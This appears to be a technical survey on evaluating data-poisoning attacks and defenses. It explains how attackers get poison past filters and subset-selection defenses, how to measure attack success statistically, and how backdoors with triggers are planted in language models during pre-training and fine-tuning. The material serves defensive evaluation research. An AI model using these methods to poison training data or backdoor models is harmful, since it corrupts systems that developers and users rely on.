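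An evaluator should normally leave the seed unknown as well, because a victim can choose it after the attacker has finished. The evaluator then has to average over seeds or retrain, but with only one architecture. Optimizing the poison for a known seed can still be a useful separate test. If that attack fails, ignorance of the seed can't be the reason. If it succeeds, the evaluator has to train victims with new seeds to find out whether the defense has a real weakness or the poison only fits one training run.

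An evaluator has to account for transfer when testing what an outsider could do, for example by posting photos online for an unknown company to collect. Transfer also matters when the victim is too large to train repeatedly and the evaluator optimizes the poison on a smaller model. Muhamed and colleagues found that poison sets chosen on one language model often helped on others, but that the file-deleting backdoor often needed a new selection for each model. If poison optimized on a smaller model fails on a large model with a defense, either the defense stopped it or it didn't transfer. The evaluator can conclude that the defense stopped it only if the same poison succeeds on that large model without the defense.

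## What can an attacker do when a defense has no usable gradient?

Many defenses make discrete decisions. An outlier filter keeps or discards a photo, clustering assigns it to a group, and a nearest-neighbour check counts how many similar photos share its label. With subset selection, the victim trains only on examples that look safe. An ensemble outputs the label with the most votes. A tiny change to a poisoned photo usually changes none of these decisions, so the attacker can't use a metagradient through the defended pipeline to find out how to change them.

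### A photo just outside the threshold

Suppose a filter discards every dog photo whose distance from the class average exceeds a threshold. Let $d$ be a photo's distance divided by that threshold. A poisoned photo at $d = 1.1$ has a weight of 0 in training, and moving it slightly leaves the weight at 0, so the gradient with respect to its pixels is also 0. A photo at $d = 0.9$ has a weight of 1. The attacker can use its gradient to make it more harmful, but that gradient doesn't depend on how close the threshold is. If harm grows with distance, the attacker pushes the photo outwards until the filter discards it.

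The simplest workaround is to replace the sharp cutoff with a smooth one, such as a sigmoid of width $s$:

$$w(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d-1)/s}}$$

With $s = 0.1$, the photo at 1.1 has a weight of 0.27, and moving it inwards by 0.05 raises the weight to 0.38. If training on this photo helps the attacker, following the gradient now moves it inside.

The result depends on the sigmoid's width, $s$. If a photo's harm is its distance times its weight, the best position under the real filter is just inside $d = 1$. With $s = 0.1$, the attacker settles at about 0.8 and gives up a fifth of the possible harm. With $s = 1$, the best position is about 1.6, where the real filter discards the photo. With $s = 0.01$, the sigmoid's gradient at 1.1 is over 400 times smaller than with $s = 0.1$, so the photo hardly moves. An attacker can start with a wide sigmoid and narrow it gradually, but should always measure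 success with the real filter.

The class average and the threshold also change with the poison. If the filter always discards 250 photos, the threshold depends on the distance of the photo at the cutoff, and its gradient jumps when another photo replaces it. An attacker who treats the average and the threshold as constants ignores both effects.

An attacker who wants a group of networks to answer "dog" can replace their majority vote with their average probability for "dog", which has a usable gradient. But the average also rises when a network that already votes "dog" becomes more confident, even though the attacker gains no vote.

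### Using the real defense in one direction only

An attacker who softens the defense optimizes against a pipeline that no victim uses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* avoids this for evasion attacks by running the real defense on the forward pass and using a smooth approximation only on the backward pass. Using the approximation on both passes worked much worse, and it failed completely against one defense. If the defense barely changes an image, the approximation can be the identity, so the backward pass skips the defense. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), which documents a software library of attacks, calls this the straight-through estimator.

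In poisoning, the attacker would apply the real filter, train on the photos it keeps, and use the sigmoid's slope in the backward calculation. The photo at 1.1 is not used in training, but the attacker can still calculate how the final loss would change if the photo's weight rose slightly above 0. Multiplying that rate of change by the sigmoid's slope gives a usable gradient. This takes extra compute because the attacker needs the discarded photos' gradients at every training step.

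The method also needs more steps, because each gradient is only approximate. This matters little in evasion, but in poisoning each extra outer step takes as much compute as several training runs. The gradient can also mislead the attacker, because it estimates the effect of a small increase in one photo's weight, while the filter may switch 200 photos from 0 to 1 at once.

A stand-in also has to resemble the defense. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes processing images so that the output is no longer close to the input, which makes the identity function a poor stand-in. The identity function is a natural first choice against PUREVQ-GAN, because the photos it rebuilds from learned patterns still look like the originals.

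If a defense makes random choices, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) used 500 random samples per gradient estimate to test a defense against evasion. In poisoning, each sample can require a metagradient through a new training run. If one metagradient takes as much compute as eight training runs, a single update of the poison with 500 samples takes as much as 4,000 runs.

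An attacker can save compute by drawing one new random choice per update and letting the errors average out over many updates. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses such random gradients to attack private training. It also tests an attack on a surrogate with the noise set to zero, which makes the gradient exact and repeatable, but the resulting poison doesn't account for the noise the victim will add.

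### Turning the filter into a constraint

Koh and colleagues found a way to avoid differentiating through the filter. In their setup, the victim filters the training data with one of five filters and then trains a linear support vector machine on what remains. The attacker doesn't know which filter the victim uses, so the poisoned data has to pass all five.

| Filter | Which points it discards | How the attacks get past it |
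|---|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from their class average | Constraint |
| Slab | Those far from their class average along the line joining the two averages | Constraint |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Clustering, or a constraint |
| SVD | Those outside the data's main directions of variation | Clustering |
| k-NN | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Clustering |

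For the L2 and slab filters, they required every poisoned point to lie in the region $\mathcal{F}_\beta$ that the filter accepts:

$$\max_{P \subseteq \mathcal{F}_\beta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\big(\theta(P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(P) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\, \theta)$$

The filter no longer appears in the inner problem, because all the poison passes it and Koh and colleagues assume for simplicity that the victim discards no clean points either. After each gradient step, the attacker moves any point that has left the allowed region to the nearest position inside it. For example, a point that ends up at 1.1 times the L2 threshold is moved back to the threshold, so it doesn't lose its gradient.

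The other filters are vulnerable to clustered poisons, and Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not weaken the attack on this type of classifier. If each class has a fixed, convex accepted region, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can replace any larger set of poisons. The attacker then has to optimize only two points, which also saves compute.

They used three methods to simplify the bilevel problem that remained:

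- The *influence attack* follows the implicit gradient.
- The *KKT attack* first chooses decoy weights, which classify test data badly but fit the clean training data fairly well. To find them, the attacker trains on the clean data plus mislabeled test examples. The attacker then looks for two accepted points whose gradients cancel the clean gradient at those weights, the idea that Lu and colleagues later applied to neural networks in Gradient Cancelling.
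- The *min-max attack* replaces the test loss with the training loss, so the attacker raises the same quantity that the victim lowers. The two levels merge into one problem, which the attacker solves by repeatedly adding the accepted point with the highest loss and updating the weights. This point must also have a low loss under the decoy weights.

The table gives the error under whichever filter protected the victim best, with 3% poison and filters that the attacker fitted once on clean data.

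| Attack | Spam error | Time to reach 17% spam error | Film review error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | – | 11.9% |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | Too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

All five filters therefore failed on both datasets. The influence attack, which stays closest to the bilevel problem, did the least damage and took over 600 times as long as the KKT attack. However, the KKT attack relies on the simplicity of the linear classifier, which lets an ordinary solver find the best poison for given decoy weights and a given split between the classes.

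The min-max attack needed the decoy weights to get past the loss filter, and without them it reached only 10% error on spam. An attacker could instead require the poison to have a low loss under the current model, but such poison would barely change the model. The decoy weights let the attacker require a low loss under the model the victim will have after the attack, which works only if the attacker predicts that model well. The loss filter became much more effective when the victim trained with a different loss function or made only a single pass through the data.

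The filters protected other datasets better. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised the error on photos of dogs and fish from 1% to 8% and barely affected the error on handwritten 1s and 7s. The attack's failure on the digits reflects real robustness, because Steinhardt and colleagues had already proved that the L2 and slab filters prevent small amounts of poison from doing serious damage.

A weak attack can make a defense look robust. On the same digits with 30% poison, the influence attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points with a frozen filter, which on its own would have suggested that the filters worked well. The attack raised the error by 7.5 points when it refitted the filter as the poison moved. Steinhardt and colleagues reached a far higher error, 40%, by shifting the class averages.

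### Penalizing poison that stands out

To use a constraint, the attacker has to know the filter's rule. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting poison, attackers tend to respond to a new filter by hiding the particular feature it checks. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead tried one general penalty against several defenses for regression. Their attacker maximizes

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(P)\big) - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{R}(P)$$

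$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the victim's error on clean held-out data, $\mathcal{R}$ is the risk of detection, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. An attacker with $\alpha = 1$ ignores the risk of detection.

To calculate $\mathcal{R}$, they fit a model to clean data and shift its predictions up and down by $\sigma$, the typical size of its errors. They then multiply the poison's squared error relative to one shifted model by its squared error relative to the other. For a single poisoned point at distance $r$ from the original prediction, $\mathcal{R}$ is proportional to $(r^2 - \sigma^2)^2$. The penalty is zero at $r = \sigma$, and about seven times as high at $3\sigma$ as at $2\sigma$. It is therefore low for points that look like ordinary noisy data but are still far enough from the prediction to do harm.

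The balance works only if the two terms are similar in size. In an example without scaling, the poison jumped from extreme outliers at $\alpha = 1$ to ordinary-looking points at $\alpha = 0.6$. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide each term by a reference value.

They optimized the poison against undefended models, then tested it on three defenses. TRIM repeatedly fits the model and keeps the points with the smallest errors. SEVER discards points whose gradients stand out, and Huber regression reduces the influence of large errors. The tests covered four datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices, with up to 45% poison. On undefended models, stealthier poison did less damage. But with $\alpha = 0.1$, most of the defenses left linear regression with a higher error than no defense. The results for small neural networks were similar.

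A defense can make a poisoning attack more damaging. TRIM, for example, discards the points with the largest errors. If enough poison lies close to the clean data, the model shifts towards the poison and the largest errors fall on genuine points, so TRIM discards those and keeps the poison.

The penalty works against defenses it wasn't designed for, but the settings favoured the attacker. Few attackers could supply 45% of the data, although Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that one might do so by compromising many identical sensors. They also set the defenses to reject 40% of the points, so when there is little poison, the defenses discard mostly clean data.

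They propose their own defense, BayesClean, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and discards points too far outside the expected range. It did better than most of the other defenses when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned. But they tested it against the same general attack, so an attacker who designed the penalty around BayesClean's rule might do more damage.

### Subset selection

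Subset selection is harder to attack because the victim may repeat the selection during training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduced EPIC, a filter that starts after 10 to 30 passes through the data. In each class, EPIC picks representative photos whose gradients together cover those of the whole class, and assigns every photo to the most similar representative. It then discards any representative that has no other photo assigned to it, and repeats the process every few passes.

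Yang and colleagues found that only about 8% of the photos poisoned by gradient matching were responsible for the attack's success, and that the gradients of these photos became isolated early in training. On 100 ready-made poison sets, their defense, EPIC, cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. Against Sleeper Agent, it cut the success rate from 79% to 12%.

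The EPIC paper's threat model assumes an attacker who knows the defense, but the attacks used to evaluate EPIC weren't optimized against it. According to the paper, an adaptive attacker would need poisons whose gradients stay close together during training, and optimizing for this would be prohibitive. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an attack. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), which describes EPIC as the state of the art, compares defenses against gradient matching and two other standard attacks.

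The compute needed is moderate for a small network. Yang and colleagues report that 40 passes with EPIC take about 20 minutes on one GPU. If a metagradient takes as much compute as eight such training runs, 100 outer steps would take about 11 days for one target and one seed. An attacker could also train a surrogate with EPIC, retrain it four times, and add a term to gradient matching that keeps the poisons' gradients close together. The five training runs would take less than two hours.

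Koh and colleagues' clustering trick suggests an even simpler test. An attacker who can add photos could add two near-copies of each effective poison. One copy could then represent the other, and EPIC would keep both. The attacker in Yang and colleagues' experiments couldn't do this, because they can only make small changes to 500 existing photos.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) tested a gradient-free attack on another subset-selection defense in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*. The defense keeps the examples about which a network stays uncertain over many passes, because networks usually learn backdoored examples quickly. The victim then trains a new network on this subset. The adaptive attack is a greedy search that starts with 50% poison and retrains for 40 passes at each of five or ten steps. The defense held, but ten steps is a small search compared with the 1,500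 oracle queries that SAILS used on language models. Gradient-free search is also much better suited to choosing among existing examples than to adjusting 1.5 million pixel values.

### Is the gradient blocked, or is the defense robust?

Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy works against every defense, so when an attack fails, the evaluator should try other workarounds before concluding that the defense works. Several checks can show whether the optimization itself caused the failure.

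One check on the attack is to remove the perturbation bound and keep raising the poison budget, since with enough poison some attack has to succeed. A filter may rightly discard a few copies of a parrot photo labeled "dog", but if such copies make up most of the dog class, the class average lies close to the parrot and the filter discards real dogs instead. If the optimizer still can't find working poison, its failure at a 1% budget isn't evidence about the defense. Passing this check doesn't show that the attack is strong at 1%, because finding good poison is much harder under tight limits.

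The evaluator can also compare the true gradient with a smooth stand-in. If the stand-in produces better poison, the true gradient was probably blocked. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) made this comparison for defenses against evasion. Attacks using the true gradient always did better, and even those using the stand-in succeeded when very large changes to the image were allowed. Both results suggest that the gradient was usable, but the comparison covered only two images.

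Another warning sign is an attack that gets weaker when the attacker accounts for the defense. Geiping and colleagues saw this with their defense that trains on its own poison. Retraining the surrogate with the defense should have helped the attacker, but it made the poison too hard to optimize, which they attribute to blocked gradients. They also suggest that the defense changes the network's features in ways that might defeat better attacks. The failed attack doesn't show which explanation is right, so an evaluator should report the strongest result from any attack, static or adaptive.

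A more direct test is to move the poison a small step down the gradient, rerun the defended pipeline with the same seed, and check whether the attacker's loss falls by about the predicted amount. This takes only two training runs. The evaluator should also count the poisoned photos whose gradient is exactly zero. If the filter discards 300 of the 500 photos and the attack cannot bring them back, it is optimizing only the other 200.

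## How many models must be trained to measure attack success?

Each training run gives only one success or failure per target, and the result can depend on the random seed. An evaluator therefore has to train many victim models to estimate a success rate.

An attack's success depends on the target as well as the seed. Huang and colleagues used poisoned frog photos to attack 20 airplane photos and found that success depended more on which airplane they chose than on the pair of classes. Remaking the poison mattered much less. For one target bird, they made the 500 poisoned dog photos six times with different seeds and trained 300 victim models on each version, and the distribution of the attacker's loss was almost the same every time. But all six versions altered the same 500 photos, so this didn't test whether the choice of photos matters. When Muhamed and colleagues varied which prompts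 they poisoned, success ranged from 3% to 80%.

### Counting successes

Suppose that the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$. The share of successes in $n$ runs then has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error over 100 runs is 5 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 40% and 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

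Small differences between defenses therefore mean little after a few runs. In Han and colleagues' comparison of filters, with 20 trials each, the attack succeeded 5% of the time against SAGE and 10% of the time against Deep k-NN. That is one success against two. To tell rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, an evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

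runs for each defense. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 430 runs per defense. At ten minutes per defended run, the 860 runs would take six GPU-days, not counting the time to make the poison. Telling 50% from 90% takes only about 20 runs each.

The standard error is misleading when every run has the same outcome, because the formula then gives zero. If the attack fails in all $n$ runs, an upper bound on its true success rate $p$ is more informative. The probability of $n$ failures in independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore about 3% after 0 successes in 100 runs, and about 14% after 0 in 20.

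### Runs that share a target

Runs on the same target are not independent. If the parrot is a hard target, the attack is hard on all eight victim models, so the eighth failure adds little information to the first seven.

In one Witches' Brew experiment, Geiping and colleagues made poison without simulating crops and flips, then tested it on ten targets with eight victims each. The poison succeeded in 32.5% of the 80 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be 5.2 points. Witches' Brew reports 12.27 points, correctly calculated from the ten per-target averages. That is 2.3 times as large, so the 80 runs give only about as much precision as 15 independent ones.

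Ten targets are also too few for the usual rule of two standard errors. For ten averages, the multiplier is 2.26, which gives a 95% interval from about 5% to 60%. Even this interval is approximate. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing language models, advises against error bars that assume a normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

The estimate of 15 runs is rough. For gradient matching's 90% success rate on ResNet-18, with a standard error of 3.87 percentage points, the same calculation gives about 60 independent runs. For another test of what appears to be the same attack, with a success rate of 91.25% and a standard error of 6.14 points, it gives about 21.

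### More targets or more victims?

The reported error also shows how the evaluator could have used the 80 runs better. Let $k$ be the number of targets and $m$ the number of victims per target. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rate between targets, and $w$ the average variance between runs on one target, then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{k}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{w}{m}\right)$$

Adding victims shrinks only the second term, while adding targets shrinks both. For the 32.5% result, $\tau^2$ is about 0.14 and $w$ is about 0.08. The table applies these values to other designs.

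| Targets | Victims per target | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 12.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 11.9 points |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 9.0 points |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.7 points |

Huang and colleagues used ten targets and trained six victim models for each. Under these assumptions, training 100 victims per target would barely have improved the estimate, but spreading the same 60 runs over 60 targets, with one victim each, would have halved the error.

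Every new target needs new poison. If making it takes as much computation as $c$ victim runs, the most efficient number of victims per target is $\sqrt{c\,w/\tau^2}$, where $w$ is the variance between victims for the same target and $\tau^2$ is the variance between targets. Once the surrogate exists, gradient matching takes about as much computation per target as one victim run, so one victim is enough. MetaPoison takes about as much as 45 runs, which gives five victims per target, close to the six that Huang and colleagues used. The full bilevel attack in the 222-GPU-day example takes as much as 3,200 defended runs per target, which gives about 42 victims. The variances come from one gradient-matching experiment, so these numbers are only a guide.

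An evaluator comparing two attacks can also use the same targets for both. A target that resists every attack then lowers both success rates and has little effect on the difference between them. Geiping and colleagues keep the targets the same by fixing the random seeds that choose the cases. They tuned their attack on other seeds, and they encourage later researchers to draw new targets because methods tuned on a fixed set may overfit to it.

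### What happened when attacks competed on equal terms

Earlier papers had used few trials and very different conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that two well-known attacks had been tested in 30 and 50 trials, always on the same pretrained models and mostly on one or two pairs of classes. A third had been tested in ten trials, with random pairs of classes.

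One benchmark tests every attack on the same 100 random combinations of a target and a set of photos to alter, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 levels. Each trial requires training a new classifier. The paper describes 100 trials as a compromise between thoroughness and computation. In the from-scratch version on CIFAR-10, the attacker uses a ResNet-18 to alter 500 photos, and the success rate is the average over three victim architectures. In the transfer version, the victim trains only a final layer on top of a frozen network that the attacker knows.

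| Attack | Original conditions | Benchmark, transfer | Benchmark, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26% |

The drop to almost zero is a partly unfair measure of feature collision and convex polytope, which rely on the victim's features staying nearly fixed. But both also did much worse in the transfer test. Small changes to the original conditions often stopped an attack. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when the victim used a ResNet-18 instead of an older design, and to 7% when Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target photo.

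Even poison budgets were hard to compare, because the percentage of photos poisoned doesn't by itself determine how strong an attacker is. With 1% of the photos poisoned, convex polytope succeeded every time on a training set of 500 photos but 26% of the time on one of 50,000. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92% over the same increase in size.

One hundred trials clearly separate Witches' Brew from the other four attacks, but can't rank those four. When there are fewer than five successes or failures, Schwarzschild and colleagues calculate the standard error as if the rate were 50%, so 0 out of 100 appears as 0% ± 5. This is more cautious than the rule of $3/n$. On the larger TinyImageNet dataset, they had enough compute for only 25 from-scratch trials. Bullseye polytope, a newer attack, succeeded 44% of the time there and Witches' Brew 32%, with standard errors of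 almost 10 points each, so either could be stronger.

Chance may also explain why the reported success rates for Witches' Brew on MobileNet-V2 differ. The benchmark lists 25%, while Geiping and colleagues report 36% on the same benchmark. With 100 trials each, this 11-point difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

Researchers must post all 100 of their poison sets to get a place on Schwarzschild and colleagues' public leaderboard, so that others can check the results. Anyone can then train more victims without making new poison. The sets are also convenient for testing a new defense, but only against a static attack, since the poison was not adapted to that defense.

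### Easy and hard targets

Choosing targets at random gives a fair average success rate, but that average can hide differences between targets as large as those Xu and colleagues found with gradient matching. They say an attack that works only on easy targets is a weaker threat than its average suggests.

*Ergodic prediction accuracy* is the clean-data accuracy used to predict difficulty without running an attack. It counts all 40 passes of each of the 100 networks, not just the last, so a photo that the networks label correctly from early on scores high. A variant replaces the correct label with the label the networks predict most often, so it also works for photos without labels.

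Looking only at the finished network isn't enough to tell how vulnerable an image is to poisoning. In one test, two groups of airplane images both had an average confidence above 99.8% at the end of training, but their accuracy throughout training differed. Gradient matching caused 47% of the harder-to-poison group to be misclassified as birds, compared with 91% of the easier group.

Xu and colleagues also measure the *poisoning distance* for a given wrong label. They take the gradient that would train a clean network to give the target that label, and find the shortest single step along it that changes the prediction. This takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong labels. Another measure, their version of the Gradient Cancelling threshold, takes about 30 seconds.

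Testing the measures took 72,000 runs, with eight victim models for each of 9,000 combinations of target and label. Adding more poison didn't remove the differences between targets. Raising the poison budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on ten hard targets only from 64% to 73%, while the rate on ten easy targets was still 70% at a budget of 0.1%.

The accuracy measure works best at the extremes. Among 200 random airplanes, its correlation with gradient matching's success was only $-0.14$. On TinyImageNet it sometimes predicted the opposite of what happened, which Xu and colleagues attribute to networks that hadn't learned the data well. It also requires 100 training runs, but an evaluator can reuse them for every target and attack.

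A network trained on clean data already gives some easy targets the attacker's label. This happened in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations, and Xu and colleagues removed these when they compared labels. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that the usual success rate ignores such cases and so overstates the poison's effect. An evaluator should train some victims on clean data and report how often they give the attacker's label alongside the attack's success rate.

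Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, which is a demanding test of an attack. A defense also has to protect the easiest targets, since an attacker who can choose the target will choose an easy one. Reporting success separately for each group helps evaluate both attacks and defenses.

### When the seed matters more

In a backdoor attack, the evaluator can add the trigger to every test input, so one trained model gives many results. But those results aren't independent, because they all depend on the same training run. Testing more inputs therefore can't replace training more models with different seeds.

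In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured attack success on a language model that detects malicious prompts. The attack makes the model call these prompts harmless when they contain the trigger, a reference to a technical standard. With one seed, success was 2% with ten poisoned examples and 100% with 25, which looked like a sudden jump. Lelle then trained three models for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, and average success rose mostly gradually from 31% to 94%.

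With 22 poisoned examples, success averaged 69%, but the standard deviation between seeds was 22 points. Testing only 60 prompts on each model would by itself produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points. Three seeds are too few to estimate such a variable rate precisely, since the 95% interval extends about 54 points either way. The fall from 79% with 21 examples to 69% with 22 is therefore no evidence that the extra example weakened the attack. Language model studies commonly use three seeds, including *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

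The random seed matters less when a backdoor almost always works. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports that the success rates of three standard image backdoors, with 5% of the data poisoned, varied by less than half a percentage point across five seeds. One run may be enough in such cases, but a good defense can lower the success rate to a range where results vary more between seeds.

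When training stops can also affect the measured success of an attack. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) studies models that several organizations train together, each holding different information about the same cases. One attack succeeded after some passes through the data and failed after the next, and its results also changed sharply with the random seed. An evaluator who tests only the final model may therefore measure an unusually high or low success rate.

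### How noise can favour either side

A defense can look much better than it is when the evaluator tests few targets. Suppose an attack always works on a fifth of targets and never on the rest. An evaluator who tests five random targets with 20 victims each has a 33% chance of seeing no success in 100 runs. The rule of $3/n$ would then give an upper bound of 3%, when the true rate is 20%. The correct bound is about 45%, because only the five targets are independent.

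Noise inflates the measured success rate when the evaluator reports the best of several attempts. Suppose ten poison sets all have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator trains eight victims on each. There is a 79% chance that at least one set succeeds on six or more victims, which gives it a measured success rate of at least 75%. Measuring the chosen set again, using only newly trained victims, removes this bias.

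Another safeguard is to decide in advance what counts as success. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of poisoned language models, required at least four of nine settings to reach 60% success with the first seed and the larger of two budgets, and five did. The full experiment, with 72 poisoned models, also showed that the learning rate determined whether the attack worked, so testing only one training recipe could have shown either success or failure.

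Some researchers pool their runs because they can't afford to repeat each one. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) had already spent several thousand dollars on experiments, and repeating every condition five times would have been too expensive. The attack averaged 51% success over 32 runs, compared with 0.25% over 32 clean runs. The best defense reduced it only to 36%. The pooled results are good evidence that the attack survives these defenses in general, but provide little evidence about any one combination of model and goal.

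An attacker who optimizes poison faces the same noise whenever they compare candidates. Counting successes would take hundreds of runs per comparison to distinguish a candidate with a 5% success rate from one with a 10% rate. Comparing the attacker's loss instead, as SAILS does, gives more information per run. But an optimizer that makes thousands of noisy comparisons will also select candidates that were just lucky, so the final success rate should be measured with new seeds. Those runs should also use ordinary batches, because full-batch training was misleading in Muhamed and colleagues' tests.

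For a full bilevel attack, testing enough targets is harder than training enough victims per target. In the 222-GPU-day example, training eight defended victims for each of the ten targets adds only 800 GPU-minutes to the attack's 320,000. Increasing the number of targets from ten to 100 would raise the total to about six GPU-years.

An evaluator could instead run gradient matching on 100 random targets, then run the bilevel attack only on a random sample of the targets where gradient matching failed. If gradient matching succeeds on 10 targets and the bilevel attack succeeds on 3 of 10 sampled from the other 90, the estimated success rate for the two attacks together is 37%. If the bilevel attack fails on all 10, it might still work on up to about a quarter of the 90.

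## Can poisons be optimized for large language models?

Language models take far more computation to train than the image classifiers in most of the attacks so far. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 13 billion weights that trains on 260 billion tokens therefore needs about

$$6 \times (1.3\times10^{10}) \times (2.6\times10^{11}) \approx 2\times10^{22}$$

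operations. Suppose an exact metagradient takes as much computation as 5 to 10 training runs, and the attacker updates the poison only 50 times. The attack then takes as much computation as 250 to 500 training runs, or $5\times10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. An AI chip that performs $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second would need 400 to 800 years. Averaging over four seeds would quadruple this. REPLAY can keep the memory manageable, since 30 saved states of 156 GB each take up less than 5 TB, but the attacker still has to do all the training.

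Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. One attack on the 13-billion-weight model would take 5% to 10% of $10^{26}$ operations, so a large developer could run it. But if the victim model took $10^{26}$ operations to train, the same attack would take at least $2.5\times10^{28}$. Attacking fine-tuning takes much less computation because each run is short, which is why SAILS could use 1,500 runs.

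### Text can't change gradually

Text adds another obstacle, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the attacker can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a point near the embedding of "dog" usually doesn't correspond to any token. The attacker can't try every text either, because a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{1200}$ different texts of 256 tokens.

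One way around this is to optimize a blend of tokens and convert it to real text afterwards. GradMM, which *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) builds on, alternates between taking a few gradient steps on the embeddings and moving each embedding back to a real token. It is designed to make synthetic fine-tuning data, but a poisoner could use the same procedure.

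Thrush and colleagues instead trained a generator to write the text, using metagradients as rewards. In their experiment with the number 67, they compared generators trained with metagradients computed through 1, 8 and 96 steps. Only the 96-step version made GPT-2's weights show the number perfectly, and it needed a second attempt. They also prove that their rewards approximate the true gradient for the generator, but the error bound grows with the square root of the number of training steps, so it offers little assurance for a full pre-training run.

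### Gradient matching during pre-training

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues came closest to optimizing poison for pre-training, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. In *Winter Soldier*, the poisoner owns a dataset and wants to find out whether someone else has trained on it. The owner picks a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of up to ten tokens, then tries to make the model learn the response without putting the secret in the training data.

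One attack applies gradient matching to a model trained on clean text, with the secret's gradient as the target. At first, each position in a poisoned text holds a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and the model receives the corresponding average of the tokens' embeddings. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient steps can adjust them. After 200 steps, the attack draws real tokens from the probabilities and scatters the resulting texts through the training data.

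The tests used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each trained from scratch. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. In the largest model, the secret tokens ranked so high among the predictions that an unpoisoned model would have only about a $10^{-55}$ chance of matching the result.

This is overwhelming evidence that the poison affected the model, but it is not an attack success rate. The test counts a secret token as a hit if it is among the model's top predictions, up to the top 20 in some tests, even if the model would normally output something else. Putting the secret itself in the training data worked better than the optimized poison.

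The poisoned texts look like strings of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make them look natural, so it is unclear whether gradient matching could produce effective poison that passes such a filter.

Influence estimates have been less successful. An attack called Infusion (Rosser and colleagues, 2026) uses them to select and alter existing training examples. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Infusion changed behavior reliably only in image models, and its effect on language models shrank as training continued.

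### Poison that needs no optimization

Most poisons for language models are much simpler. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe early attacks that used a rare string such as "cf" as the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues used the same basic idea in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, but pre-trained much larger models.

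Each of their poisoned documents starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the backdoor writes gibberish whenever it sees the trigger. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much data. For each of these eight setups, they used 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

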